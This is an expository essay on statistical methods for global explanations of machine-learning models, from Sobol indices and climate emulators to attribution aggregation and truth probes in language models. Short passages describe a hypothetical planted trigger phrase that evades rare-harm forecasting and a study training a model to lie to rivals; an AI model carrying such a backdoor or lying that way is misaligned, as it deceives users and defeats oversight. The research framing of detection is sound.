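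A row of $A$ and the matching row of the hybrid differ only in $x_i$, so the average squared difference between their outputs gives the total index by Sobol′'s replacement formula. A row of $B$ and the matching row of the hybrid share only $x_i$, so any correlation between their outputs must come from $x_i$, and the strength of that correlation gives the first-order index.

The same runs also give $T_{ij}$, the total index of a pair of features as a group, through a comparison of the hybrids for $i$ and $j$, which differ only in those two columns. $T_i + T_j - T_{ij}$ is then the share of variance from all interactions that involve both features. To isolate the interaction between just those two, the analyst needs $d$ more tables, each a copy of $B$ with one column from $A$. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) credits both designs to theorems that Saltelli published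 in 2002. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) derives the same numbers of runs, and SALib, another software library, uses them.

If the 500 inputs are the tokens of a prompt and each run takes one second, 502,000 runs take nearly six days on one machine. There are 124,750 pairs of tokens, and the million runs in the third row cover them all because each run is used in many comparisons. But the estimates for individual pairs would be mostly noise. The pairs' shares of the variance can't add up to more than 1, so the average pair accounts for less than 0.001% of it, and a sample of 1,000 can't measure a share that small.

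Gradients take much less computation, but they only bound the total index, and they don't bound it for discrete tokens. An analyst who needs the index itself can still save computation by screening first. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* recommends a design in which a few starting points are enough for screening, and the analyst can add more later to estimate total indices.

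Pooling local explanations can also be slow. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, studied Anchor, which scores a word by how often the model's decision stays the same when the word is kept and the rest of the document changes at random. Running the released software on 10,000 documents took almost two days. Better code reduced this to just over an hour, and further shortcuts made the computation up to 30 times faster with little loss of quality.

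### How climate modellers pay less

Estimating first-order and total indices for a climate model with 23 uncertain parameters would require 25,000 runs. At one day per run, running them one after another would take 68 years. Climate modellers instead run the model a few hundred times, fit an emulator to the results, and sample from the emulator.

In *Uncertainty in aerosol effective radiative forcing from anthropogenic and natural aerosol parameters*, Bhatti, Watson-Parris and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study aerosols, small airborne particles such as smoke, dust and sulfate. Aerosols reflect or absorb sunlight and make clouds brighter. The researchers wanted to know how much the change in aerosols between 1850 and 2010 had altered the planet's energy balance, and which of 23 parameters made the answer uncertain.

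They ran the model with 221 combinations of parameter values, once with aerosol emissions for 1850 and once with those for 2010. One combination was the standard setting. They chose the other 220 by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each parameter's range into as many bins as there are combinations to choose and uses each bin once. Among such designs, they looked for one that kept the points far apart. All the parameters therefore varied together, unlike in the 2004 Hadley Centre study.

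The emulator was a *Gaussian process*. It predicts the output for a new combination as a weighted sum of the outputs from the runs, giving more weight to runs whose combinations are close to the new one. The team used it to generate 3 million variants of the model and estimated the distribution of the aerosol effect from them. They calculated the variance shares from a separate set of 200,000 variants.

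The average effect was −1.24 watts per square metre (negative values mean cooling), with a 5 to 95% range of −1.59 to −0.89. Fossil fuel emissions accounted for 19% of the variance, sulfur dioxide from human activity for 15%, the size of particles from burning vegetation for 13%, and the amount of such burning for 11%. The ten least important parameters together accounted for 2.2%. The 23 shares add up to 100%, so either interactions were negligible or the team rescaled the shares.

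The ranking changed from region to region. Parameters related to burning vegetation accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the global average but 50% over Africa. The results also depended on the minimum number of droplets in a cloud, which the team had fixed in the first analysis at the standard model's value of 40 per cubic centimetre. When Bhatti and colleagues let it vary from 1 to 40, the average cooling became 29% stronger and the range widened to −2.22 to −1.08. They had already varied this parameter in the 221 combinations, so they could use the emulator to get the new results without running the climate model again. An emulator makes it possible to repeat an analysis for another input distribution with little computation, as long as the original runs covered that distribution.

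### How wrong can an emulator be?

Taking 3 million samples from an emulator makes the sampling error tiny but does not reduce the emulator's errors. The usual check is to hold back some model runs, predict them with the emulator, and compute $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the output's variance.

This score limits how wrong the indices can be. Let $\delta = 1 - R^2$ over the whole input distribution, and let $s$ be the total effect of input $i$ in the emulator, as a share of the real model's variance. The emulator's error can at worst reinforce or cancel that effect, so

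$$\left(\sqrt{s} - \sqrt{\delta}\right)^2 \le T_i \le \left(\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where the lower limit applies if $s$ is larger than $\delta$. An emulator with an $R^2$ of 0.96 sounds excellent. Yet if it gives an input 25% of the variance, the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The guarantee is more useful for discarding inputs. If the emulator doesn't use an input at all, the input's total index is at most 0.04.

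These are worst cases, but they assume that the analyst knows $R^2$ exactly, which is impossible with a few dozen test runs. Suppose the model behaves differently in 1% of the parameter space. A random test set of 52 runs has a 59% chance of missing that region entirely, and the training runs may include too few points there for the emulator to learn from. The test runs also can't reveal errors outside the sampled ranges. Such errors matter most for rare extremes, because an emulator that smooths over a narrow region can have a high $R^2$ and still be wrong about whether the output ever crosses a threshold there.

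Emulators work with so few runs because climate models' outputs often depend mainly on a few parameters, acting separately or in small groups. *A simple emulator that enables interpretation of parameter-output relationships* (Yang, 2024) tests an emulator that assumes this structure, adding up curves for single parameters and surfaces for groups of two or three. The test uses existing runs of two climate models with 45 parameters each. One set comes from *An Extensible Perturbed Parameter Ensemble (PPE) for the Community Atmosphere Model* (Eidhammer, Gettelman and colleagues), which ran 263 combinations of parameter values.

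For the other model, NASA's ModelE3, Yang fitted the additive emulator to 611 runs and tested it on 140. Yang compared it with a neural network, which could in principle learn interactions of any size. The emulator's $R^2$ was within 0.05 of the network's for 20 of 33 outputs, and more than 0.05 higher for two. The network's $R^2$ was higher for the other 11, by up to 0.32. Single parameters accounted for most of the emulator's accuracy, and pairs usually contributed more than groups of three.

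This is good evidence that low-order structure can suffice for many outputs. But with only 611 runs, neither emulator could have learned a complicated interaction among many parameters, so their agreement doesn't rule one out. Many small effects also added up. For the heat the planet radiates to space, five terms that each reduced the error by only 2–5% together reduced it by more than 15%. Both emulators did worse on the model Eidhammer and colleagues had run, and for some outputs they were worse than predicting the average.

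The number of runs needed also depends on the output. In ModelE3, 300 runs were enough for one measure of outgoing heat, but for a measure of atmospheric circulation, another 100 runs increased the explained share by nearly 15 percentage points. The contribution of the most important parameters changed little between 100 and 400 runs, so the extra runs mainly helped detect weaker effects. A claim about which parameters matter most therefore needs fewer runs than a claim that the rest don't matter.

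### Do neural networks allow the same saving?

An emulator can replace a neural network if the analyst varies only a few continuous inputs, as Bahr and colleagues did with the weld photograph. A network's response to a prompt is harder to emulate because the prompt may have hundreds of discrete tokens.

Some researchers simplify the problem by taking a single prompt and either keeping or masking each token. A prompt of $n$ tokens then has $2^n$ versions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the model's output on each version as

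$$f(m) = \sum_u F_u\,(-1)^{m_u},$$

where $u$ runs over all sets of tokens and $m_u$ is the number of tokens in $u$ that the mask $m$ keeps. If each token is masked independently half the time, $F_u^2$ is the variance $V_u$ due to the set $u$. This is the same variance decomposition as before, applied to masked copies of one prompt.

For 100 tokens there are about $10^{30}$ coefficients, so finding them all is infeasible. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large (*sparsity*) and that the large ones involve few tokens (*low degree*). In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, SPEX finds that "never" and "fails" act together, whereas methods that score single words give each a separate positive score.

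SPEX chooses masks that lump the coefficients into groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, its sign flips in a recognisable pattern as the masks shift, and the pattern identifies the tokens. The decoding method comes from error-correcting codes. The number of runs is roughly

$$C\,2^b\,t \log_2 n,$$

where $2^b$ is the number of groups, $C$ is the number of independent groupings, and $t$ is approximately the largest number of tokens in an interaction that the method can find. With the team's settings ($C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$), this comes to about 25,000 runs for 100 tokens and 38,000 for 1,000. Multiplying the length by ten therefore adds only about half to the cost.

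*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs further by also assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*. If three tokens have a large joint coefficient, most pairs among them should have large coefficients too. The method fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and reads the interactions from the trees. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, it matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. In both tasks, when one element was removed from a large interaction, the remaining subset was also large more than 80% of the time, though this check covered only 20 samples.

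There is other evidence for sparsity. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3–5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled interactions from 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset, and most were close to zero. But in a long prompt, even a small percentage can be a huge number of interactions. With 10 tokens, 3% of the interactions is about 31, whereas with 100 tokens it is more than $10^{28}$. Long prompts are therefore manageable only if the number of large interactions stays small.

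Both methods would fail on a model whose output depends only on whether the number of tokens is even, like the earlier example with 1,000 features. Apart from the average, the model has only one nonzero coefficient, so it is sparse, but that coefficient involves every token and those for smaller groups of tokens are all zero. Low degree is probably a safe assumption for ordinary reviews, but less so for a long calculation or code, where changing any one of many symbols can change the answer.

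Both methods also explain only one prompt at a time. The ProxySPEX experiments used from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ masked versions of each prompt, or about 9,000 to 36,000 for a prompt of $n = 500$ words. Explaining 1,000 such prompts would take at least 9 million runs, far more than the 502,000 needed for total indices over a whole distribution. The variance is also computed over prompts with about half their words missing, which users rarely send.

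Even with unlimited computing power, the analyst would have to decide how to combine the results. The third and fourth words of one review have nothing in common with those of the next, so averaging their interaction across reviews would be meaningless, as would a total index for the 212th token. A global claim needs features that mean the same thing in every prompt, such as the customer's name, the language, or whether the request is polite. Using such features also reduces the number of runs. With ten of them and $N = 1{,}000$, first-order and total indices take 12,000 runs, provided the features can vary independently.

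### How precise is an average?

The standard error of an average over $n$ independent inputs is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For a relative standard error of 10%, the sample size must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{\text{CV}}{0.1}\right)^2,$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Scores that vary about as much as their mean have a CV of 1, so 100 inputs are enough. A CV of 3 requires 900 inputs. The same formula applies to patching scores, which vary from prompt to prompt.

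To estimate total indices, the analyst averages squared differences between pairs of runs. If the differences are normally distributed, the CV of their squares is $\sqrt{2}$, so 200 pairs give a relative standard error of 10% and 1,000 give 4.5%. But if a feature changes the output on only one input in 1,000, and always by the same amount, the CV is about 32. The analyst then needs about 100,000 pairs to get a relative standard error of 10%, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing the effect.

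Mor and colleagues describe how noise can distort a list of important words. Summing a word's scores over all its occurrences can rank a common word such as "the" highly because many small errors add up. Averaging the scores can put a word that appears only once at the top because of a single high score. They propose a statistical model that separates real influence from noise, and within seconds it produced a better list than sums or averages did after ten minutes.

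Rankings are less certain than the scores behind them, because two scores can both be fairly precise and still be too close to rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from seven features and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP. They repeated this for 1,000 random samples of 50 observations. Two rankings that differed only in the order of month and type of day (working day or not) appeared in 69.4% and 29.1% of the samples. If the difference between the two features' scores is roughly normal, reducing the chance of a reversal from 29% to 2.5% would take about 630 observations per sample.

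Neuhof and Benjamini therefore give each feature a range of possible ranks. Their method compares every pair of features on the same inputs, tests whether the difference could be due to chance, and adjusts for the number of tests. For example, if there are seven features, one that scores significantly below two others and significantly above three gets a range of third to fourth. All the ranges are correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so an analyst can still rely on them after picking out the top features. In simulations the ranges were wider than necessary, but the guarantee can fail when a few inputs have extremely large scores.

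The adjustment requires more samples as the number of features grows. With 500 features, there are 124,750 pairs and two possible directions for each. Under the simplest adjustment, a gap between two features then needs roughly nine times as many samples to reach significance as it would in a single test. The ranges also cover only the error from sampling inputs, so they don't measure how much the ranking would change with a different importance measure or way of filling in missing features.

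### Claims that something never happens

If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each input, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest probability that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A thousand clean samples show the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing it is below one in a million takes 3 million clean samples, and a service that answers a billion requests could still produce up to 1,000 failures.

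The samples must be independent draws from the distribution that the claim covers. If an analyst collects 3,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the 3 million answers provide little evidence about other prompts. The bound on the share of prompts that can readily produce the behaviour is still about 0.3%. The analyst must also recognise every failure. If the checker catches only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The bound doesn't apply to people who are trying to cause a failure, because they don't draw prompts at random.

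*Importance sampling* can measure rarer behaviour by looking where it is more likely. The analyst draws inputs from another distribution $Q$, which produces the behaviour more often, and corrects for the difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{behaviour on } x_j]\,\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}.$$

An input that is 1,000 times as common under $Q$ as under $P$ gets a weight of 1/1,000. The analyst must be able to calculate both probabilities, which is rarely possible for real users' prompts. $Q$ must also cover every way the behaviour can arise. If it almost never produces one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

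*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a method that uses the model's internals. This method fits a probability distribution to the model's logits on ordinary inputs and extends it to the region where the rare output would have the highest logit. It can give an estimate even if the output never appears in the sample, but it assumes that the fitted shape still holds far from the data. On small language models with precisely defined input distributions, both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate.

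Extrapolation can also start from the model's probabilities for individual prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response, even when the usual response was harmless. The highest probability in a sample grew predictably with the number of prompts. They extended this trend to forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecast assumes that the additional prompts come from the same distribution and that the trend continues. The trend could fail if the model has a planted trigger phrase that appears in none of the tested prompts. Such a model might be almost certain to respond harmfully to any prompt with the phrase and extremely unlikely to do so for any other prompt.

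## How can a general claim drawn from local explanations be tested?

Some patterns in local explanations are accidents of the sample. To test whether a pattern is general, an analyst can state it as a prediction and check it on inputs that weren't used to find it. The prediction can be about the explanations of new inputs ("stop words will score close to zero") or about the model's outputs ("deleting a stop word won't change the label"). One of these predictions can hold while the other fails, because attributions sometimes describe the model inaccurately.

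### Rules about attributions

Zhou and colleagues designed their ExSum framework (short for "explanation summary") to test predictions about attributions. An ExSum rule specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. Let $A$ be the set of words that the rule applies to, $B$ the range, and $e(u)$ the attribution of a word $u$. To draw a random word, the analyst picks a random input and then a random word in it. The rule then gets three scores:

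$$\text{coverage} = P(u \in A), \qquad \text{validity} = P\big(e(u) \in B \mid u \in A\big), \qquad \text{sharpness} = 1 - P\big(e(u') \in B\big),$$

where $u'$ is any random word, whether or not the rule applies to it. (The full definition of sharpness leaves out scores exactly equal to $e(u)$, so that a rule doesn't lose sharpness just because many words score exactly zero.) Validity alone is easy to achieve, since the range from −1 to 1 contains every score. Sharpness corrects for this. A rule with a sharpness of 80% has a range that contains 20% of all words' scores, so its validity is informative only if it is well above 20%.

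One rule for the film-review classifier is that strongly negative adjectives score between −1 and −0.06. These adjectives make up 3.2% of words, and 91.6% of them score in that range. A random word would do so only 16.5% of the time (a sharpness of 83.5%), so knowing that a word is a strongly negative adjective tells us a lot about its score.

The rule for stop words is much weaker. It covers 47.5% of words, but its ranges must run from −0.07 to 0.12 on average to reach a validity of about 91%, and random words fall in these ranges 76.5% of the time. By contrast, the rule suggested by "memorable" is very sharp (99.8%) but almost never valid.

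Zhou and colleagues used 300 sentences to write nine rules that together cover every word, then tested the rules on 1,910 other sentences. Validity fell only slightly, from 90.7% to 89.4%. But sharpness was only 26.2%, so the same ranges would be right about 74% of the time for random words. They call this a crude understanding of the model.

They also simulated people who generalise from a few explanations. One simulated reader starts with a belief, such as "stop words score within 0.05 of zero", and adjusts it to fit the sentences it reads. Another starts with no belief and uses the range that contains the middle 90% of the observed scores. The table shows how valid their conclusions were on new sentences, averaged over five random selections.

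| Sentences read | Belief, positive words | Belief, stop words | Observed range, positive words | Observed range, stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 58% | 45% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 56% | 75% | 84% |
| 30 | 66% | 57% | 82% | 86% |

Only the reader without a prior belief reliably benefited from reading more explanations, and after 30 sentences that reader's ranges had a sharpness of only about 25%.

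Some of the team's first impressions also turned out to be wrong. In several reviews, they noticed that the name of an actor or director had a positive score, but when they checked more names, the scores were small, mostly between −0.06 and 0.10. Checking did support their impression that negation words such as "not" and "nothing" nearly always have negative scores, whatever the sentiment of the word they modify.

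The paraphrase model shows why the test needs new inputs. Zhou and colleagues gave each of more than 2,000 words its own range, based on its average score in 500 examples. Validity was 90.8% on those examples but 84.4% on new ones, where 18% of the words had no range. Eleven handwritten rules had almost the same validity on both sets, 90.3% and 90.0%.

### When the attributions are wrong

ExSum tests whether a rule fits the attributions, but it doesn't check that the attributions accurately describe the model. If a faulty explainer gives every word a score of zero, the rule "every word scores exactly zero" has perfect coverage, validity and sharpness, even though we learn nothing about the model from it.

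Other tests of this kind also depend on the local explanations being correct. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023) states hypotheses about SHAP values and checks them across inputs. For an image model with 91.5% accuracy, attributions to the objects that should determine the label did not account for the model's success. The paper concludes that the model relies on spurious correlations, but this follows only if the attributions are correct.

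A general claim can recur when the analysis is repeated and still misdescribe the model. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) randomly splits the images that show a behaviour into two halves and measures how far the most frequent explanations overlap. An explainer that makes the same mistake on every image would pass this test. It therefore makes sense to score reproducibility and faithfulness separately, as *XAI-Refine* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does for models that estimate age from brain scans. It keeps an explanation only if it recurs across training runs and also passes a check against the model, such as changing the input and observing the response. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) proposes five consistency relations between attributions and model behaviour, which analysts can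 check without knowing the correct attributions.

### Deleting the words that rank highest

A direct way to test a global ranking is to delete the highest-ranked features and see how much the output changes. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (GALE; van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) applied this test to LIME. LIME explains one prediction by altering the input many times, fitting a linear model to the outputs, and using its coefficients as attributions.

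Let $W_{ij}$ be the attribution of word $j$ in document $i$. The team compared three ways to pool these scores:

$$I_j^{\text{root}} = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i |W_{ij}|, \qquad I_j^{\text{class}} = h_j\, I_j^{\text{root}}.$$

LIME's inventors proposed the root formula. In the average, $n_j$ is the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero score. In the class-weighted formula, $h_j$ is near 1 if the word's scores are concentrated in one predicted class and near 0 if they are spread over many.

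The team deleted words from each document in the order of each ranking and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class. They used two networks, one classifying the sentiment of short sentences (85% accuracy) and the other sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics (about 75%). The root ranking did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its top words mattered no more than random ones. Like the sums that Mor and colleagues examined, it tends to place common words near the top.

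The other two rankings did clearly better. The average did slightly better for sentiment, and the class-weighted score did better for topics. A word that is decisive for posts about hockey may matter little elsewhere, so averaging over all topics understates its importance.

These results show that the choice of formula can determine whether a global ranking is any good. They are weaker evidence that the better rankings generalise, because van der Linden and colleagues computed the rankings and ran the deletions on the same documents. If a word occurs in only one document, its average is its local score there, so deleting it tests only the local explanation. Deleting up to 20 words from a short sentence also leaves text that no user would write.

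### How people read global summaries

An accurate ranking can still mislead its readers. Seven of the ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues first interviewed came back for another session of about an hour. Each worked with either the income model or the mortality model. They first saw the usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP, along with plots of individual features, and described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and what they would check next. Then they answered again with three more rankings, which ordered features by the full range of their SHAP values, by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those values, and by how often a feature was among the top three for a person.

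The feature rankings depended on the summary measure. In the income model, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by full range because of a few extreme values.

Most participants described the model in terms of a few top features when they had only the usual ranking. The extra rankings made them less certain, and one said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". Five of the seven treated disagreements between rankings as something to investigate. One participant found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error.

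Three participants looked for features near the top of all four rankings, and this agreement made them more confident. It should have reassured them only a little, because the rankings all summarise the same SHAP values and would share any errors in them.

The study was small and had no comparison group. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so answering the questions a second time may have changed some answers. The study recorded how confident participants were, but not whether their descriptions of the model were true. Several participants worried that comparing rankings would take too long in practice.

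### Adding direction and uncertainty

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, add some of the missing information to the ranking. Their method fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, using only the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. The table gives each feature's coefficient with a confidence interval and a stability score, which is 1 if the coefficient doesn't change when the analyst resamples the inputs. The table also gives the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the model's output that the regression reproduces.

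These are the top three features for a random forest that predicts house prices in California:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but the regression shows no clear direction for its effect. A reader who saw only the ranking might assume there was one. The fidelity is 0.765, so the linear summary leaves almost a quarter of the variance unexplained.

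Even a clear coefficient gives only an overall direction, so raising median income could still lower the predicted price in some districts. A feature with a coefficient near zero can also be important. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can rank first and have a coefficient of exactly zero if it acts only through its square. The confidence intervals also don't account for the use of SHAP to select the features beforehand. The real-data experiments cover only random forests on seven tables of numerical data. On the bicycle rental table, fidelity was just 0.40 and 36% of the selected features had no clear direction.

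### Finding a rare shortcut in images

Pixel attributions are hard to average across images because the same object appears in different places. To avoid this problem, Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a second model to label regions such as "eyes" or "mane". They average the attributions within each region and compare regions across images in "segment attribution tables".

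One test of the method used networks that distinguish horses from zebras. Watermarks were added to the corners of varying proportions of the zebra photographs used in training. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra photographs had one, or about 7.5% of all the training images. Accuracy was a weaker indicator of the problem. When 25% of the zebra photographs had watermarks, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3 out of 12 regions, but accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks.

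However, Hinns and Martens computed these tables on a test set in which every zebra had a watermark, although this shortcut was rare in training. Suppose instead that 15% of the explained images have a watermark, and that it ranks second in those and twelfth in the rest. Its average rank is then 10.5, so it looks unimportant. The method can avoid this by averaging only over images that contain the region, but the result is then based on fewer images. They also told the labelling model to look for watermarks. An analyst who didn't suspect watermarks might never have included that region.

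Comparing accuracy is also a coarse test, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. Adding a watermark to each photograph and measuring the change in the logit would probably have revealed the shortcut sooner, without any attributions.

### Predicting outputs with a few simple models

Some local explanations are themselves small models, so they can predict outputs for other inputs. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) generates about 500 of them, most of them linear, and searches for a few that can replace the full set. Each step of the search adds the local model that most improves the fit. On many of the paper's twelve datasets, five local models predicted the original model's outputs on held-out data about as well as all 500, and sometimes better.

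It is hard to know which of the five local models to use for a new input. The earlier one-feature model $B$ consists of two lines, $3x$ and $-x$. At $x = 0.5$ these give 1.5 and −0.5, and only the second is correct. Seppäläinen and colleagues match each new input to the most similar training input and use the local model that worked best on that training input. They also report coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one of the five is accurate enough. Coverage is optimistic because picking the right local model requires knowing the original model's output.

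On the census income data, a single linear model had a lower average error on new inputs than the full set of local models, but it was accurate enough for only about 60% of inputs. Average error also depends on where the test inputs lie. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most test points were far from the input being explained. The simple model fitted better there than nearby, so the average error was a poor measure of the fit near that input.

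In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) use attributions to choose features, then build rules that predict a network's label from ranges of those features. They tested the rules on new data for 700 networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. The average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 across datasets. Shorter rules can be less accurate. On one credit dataset, rules with about 14 parts scored 0.86, while a competing method's rules, with about 68 parts, scored 0.89.

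Accurate predictions on ordinary data still don't show which features a network uses, as in the earlier example of two sensors that always agree. To find that out, the analyst has to change one feature and leave the others alone.

### Changing the feature and checking the output

Researchers already use altered inputs to test individual explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a different question about the same text, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation is useful if it improves the guess. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also measures improvement over a guess made without the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from language models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because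 they were confident, specific and often wrong.

An analyst can test a general claim in much the same way:

1. State the claim as a number, and specify the output, the input distribution and the result that would refute the claim.
2. Draw fresh inputs from that distribution, enough of them for the precision the claim needs.
3. Change the feature in each input, keep everything else the same, and check that the altered inputs are still realistic.
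4. Run the model on both versions and compare the change in output with the prediction. Make a similar but irrelevant change as a control.

The rule that strongly negative adjectives have negative scores suggests that replacing one with a neutral adjective should raise the logit for "positive", say in at least 90% of reviews. Suppose the analyst tries this on 400 new reviews and the logit rises in 340 of them, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 88%, so the claim is false as stated. As a control, the analyst swaps one neutral adjective for another. If that raised the logit almost as often, the editing itself would probably cause much of the effect. Otherwise, the analyst could lower the claim to 80%, but would need new reviews to test it, because the new number came from these 400.

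## Does a probe that works on one dataset measure the same thing on others?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones in one dataset may be detecting truth or another feature that correlates with truth in that dataset.

### Training and scoring a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They ran each statement through a language model and recorded one layer's activation at the final full stop, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in their main model, Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the average activation to get a centred activation $\tilde h$, and chose the weights $w$ that bring the probe's reading, $\sigma(w \cdot \tilde h)$, as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. They fitted the weights on 70% of their 1,594 statements about cities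 and tested the probe on the rest.

The usual test score is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, and 0.5 is chance. At 0.28, the false statement scores higher 72% of the time, and flipping the sign of every weight would raise the AUROC to 0.72. A very low AUROC therefore doesn't mean the activations contain no information about truth.

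The AUROC also does not depend on where the cut-off between "true" and "false" lies. A probe can have an AUROC of 1 on each of two datasets even if every statement in one scores higher than every statement in the other. In that case, no single cut-off would classify both datasets correctly.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. People often conclude from a high score that the model represents truth along this direction. This global claim extends far beyond statements about cities, since it implies that the same weights would also distinguish true statements from false ones in arithmetic, fiction or a conversation with a user.

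### When two properties always vary together

Statisticians call two effects *aliased*, or confounded, when the data can't separate them. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a chemical process run four times, twice at 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst and twice at 200 degrees with 1.5%. If the yield differs, no analysis of these runs can determine whether the temperature or the catalyst was responsible. More runs of the same two kinds would only measure the combined effect more precisely. NIST's statistics handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes how engineers deliberately accept some aliasing to save runs, assuming that one of the aliased effects is negligible. Someone who trains a probe on a narrow dataset makes the same kind of assumption, often without noticing.

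Suppose a model's reply can be true ($t = 1$) or false ($t = -1$), and its instructions tell it to be honest ($i = 1$) or to lie ($i = -1$). A researcher collects true replies under the honest instruction and false replies under the lying one, so $t = i$ in every example. Suppose also that the activation consists of two numbers, $t$ and $2i$, so the instruction has the stronger signal. Many probe weights separate these examples perfectly. Standard fitting penalises large weights, which makes the weights proportional to 1 and 2 and the probe's score proportional to $t + 4i$.

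| Reply | Instruction | Score after aliased training | Score after crossed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Be honest | 5 | 1 |
| False | Be honest | 3 | −1 |
| True | Lie | −3 | 1 |
| False | Lie | −5 | −1 |

The aliased training data contain only the first and last rows, and the AUROC there is 1. It would also be 1 on any held-out sample of the same kind. The AUROC is 0.75 on all four rows together and 0 on the middle two alone, where truth and instruction disagree. It is 1 on the last two rows because both replies come with the same instruction, so the instruction's effect cancels.

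In a *crossed* design, all four combinations of truth and instruction occur equally often, so the two are uncorrelated. The fitted probe therefore gives the instruction no weight, and its output matches the truth in every row.

Crossing also separates truth from compliance with the instruction. A reply complies when $t \times i = 1$. If every training example has an honest instruction, $i$ is always 1, so truth and compliance are identical. Keeping the instruction constant therefore doesn't separate them.

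### Probes trained on narrow data

A simple statement that a city is in a country is true exactly when the two belong together. Negation reverses this, so "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true because Paris and Australia don't belong together. Poulis and colleagues trained probes only on statements without "not". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both kinds of statement. Anyone who claims to have found a truth direction therefore has to say which layer it is in.

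Even in later layers, the probes didn't transfer to every task. A probe trained on statements counting the cities in two-item lists scored 0.57 on five-item lists, while a probe trained on the five-item lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the fitted directions substantially.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report that bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. A probe trained only on ally prompts can't distinguish the true bit from the prescribed answer, because the two are the same by design. On rival prompts they are opposites, so this probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always add up to 1.

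Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival in the evaluation a false answer. At the final layer, probes trained on ally prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model no longer represented the true bit.

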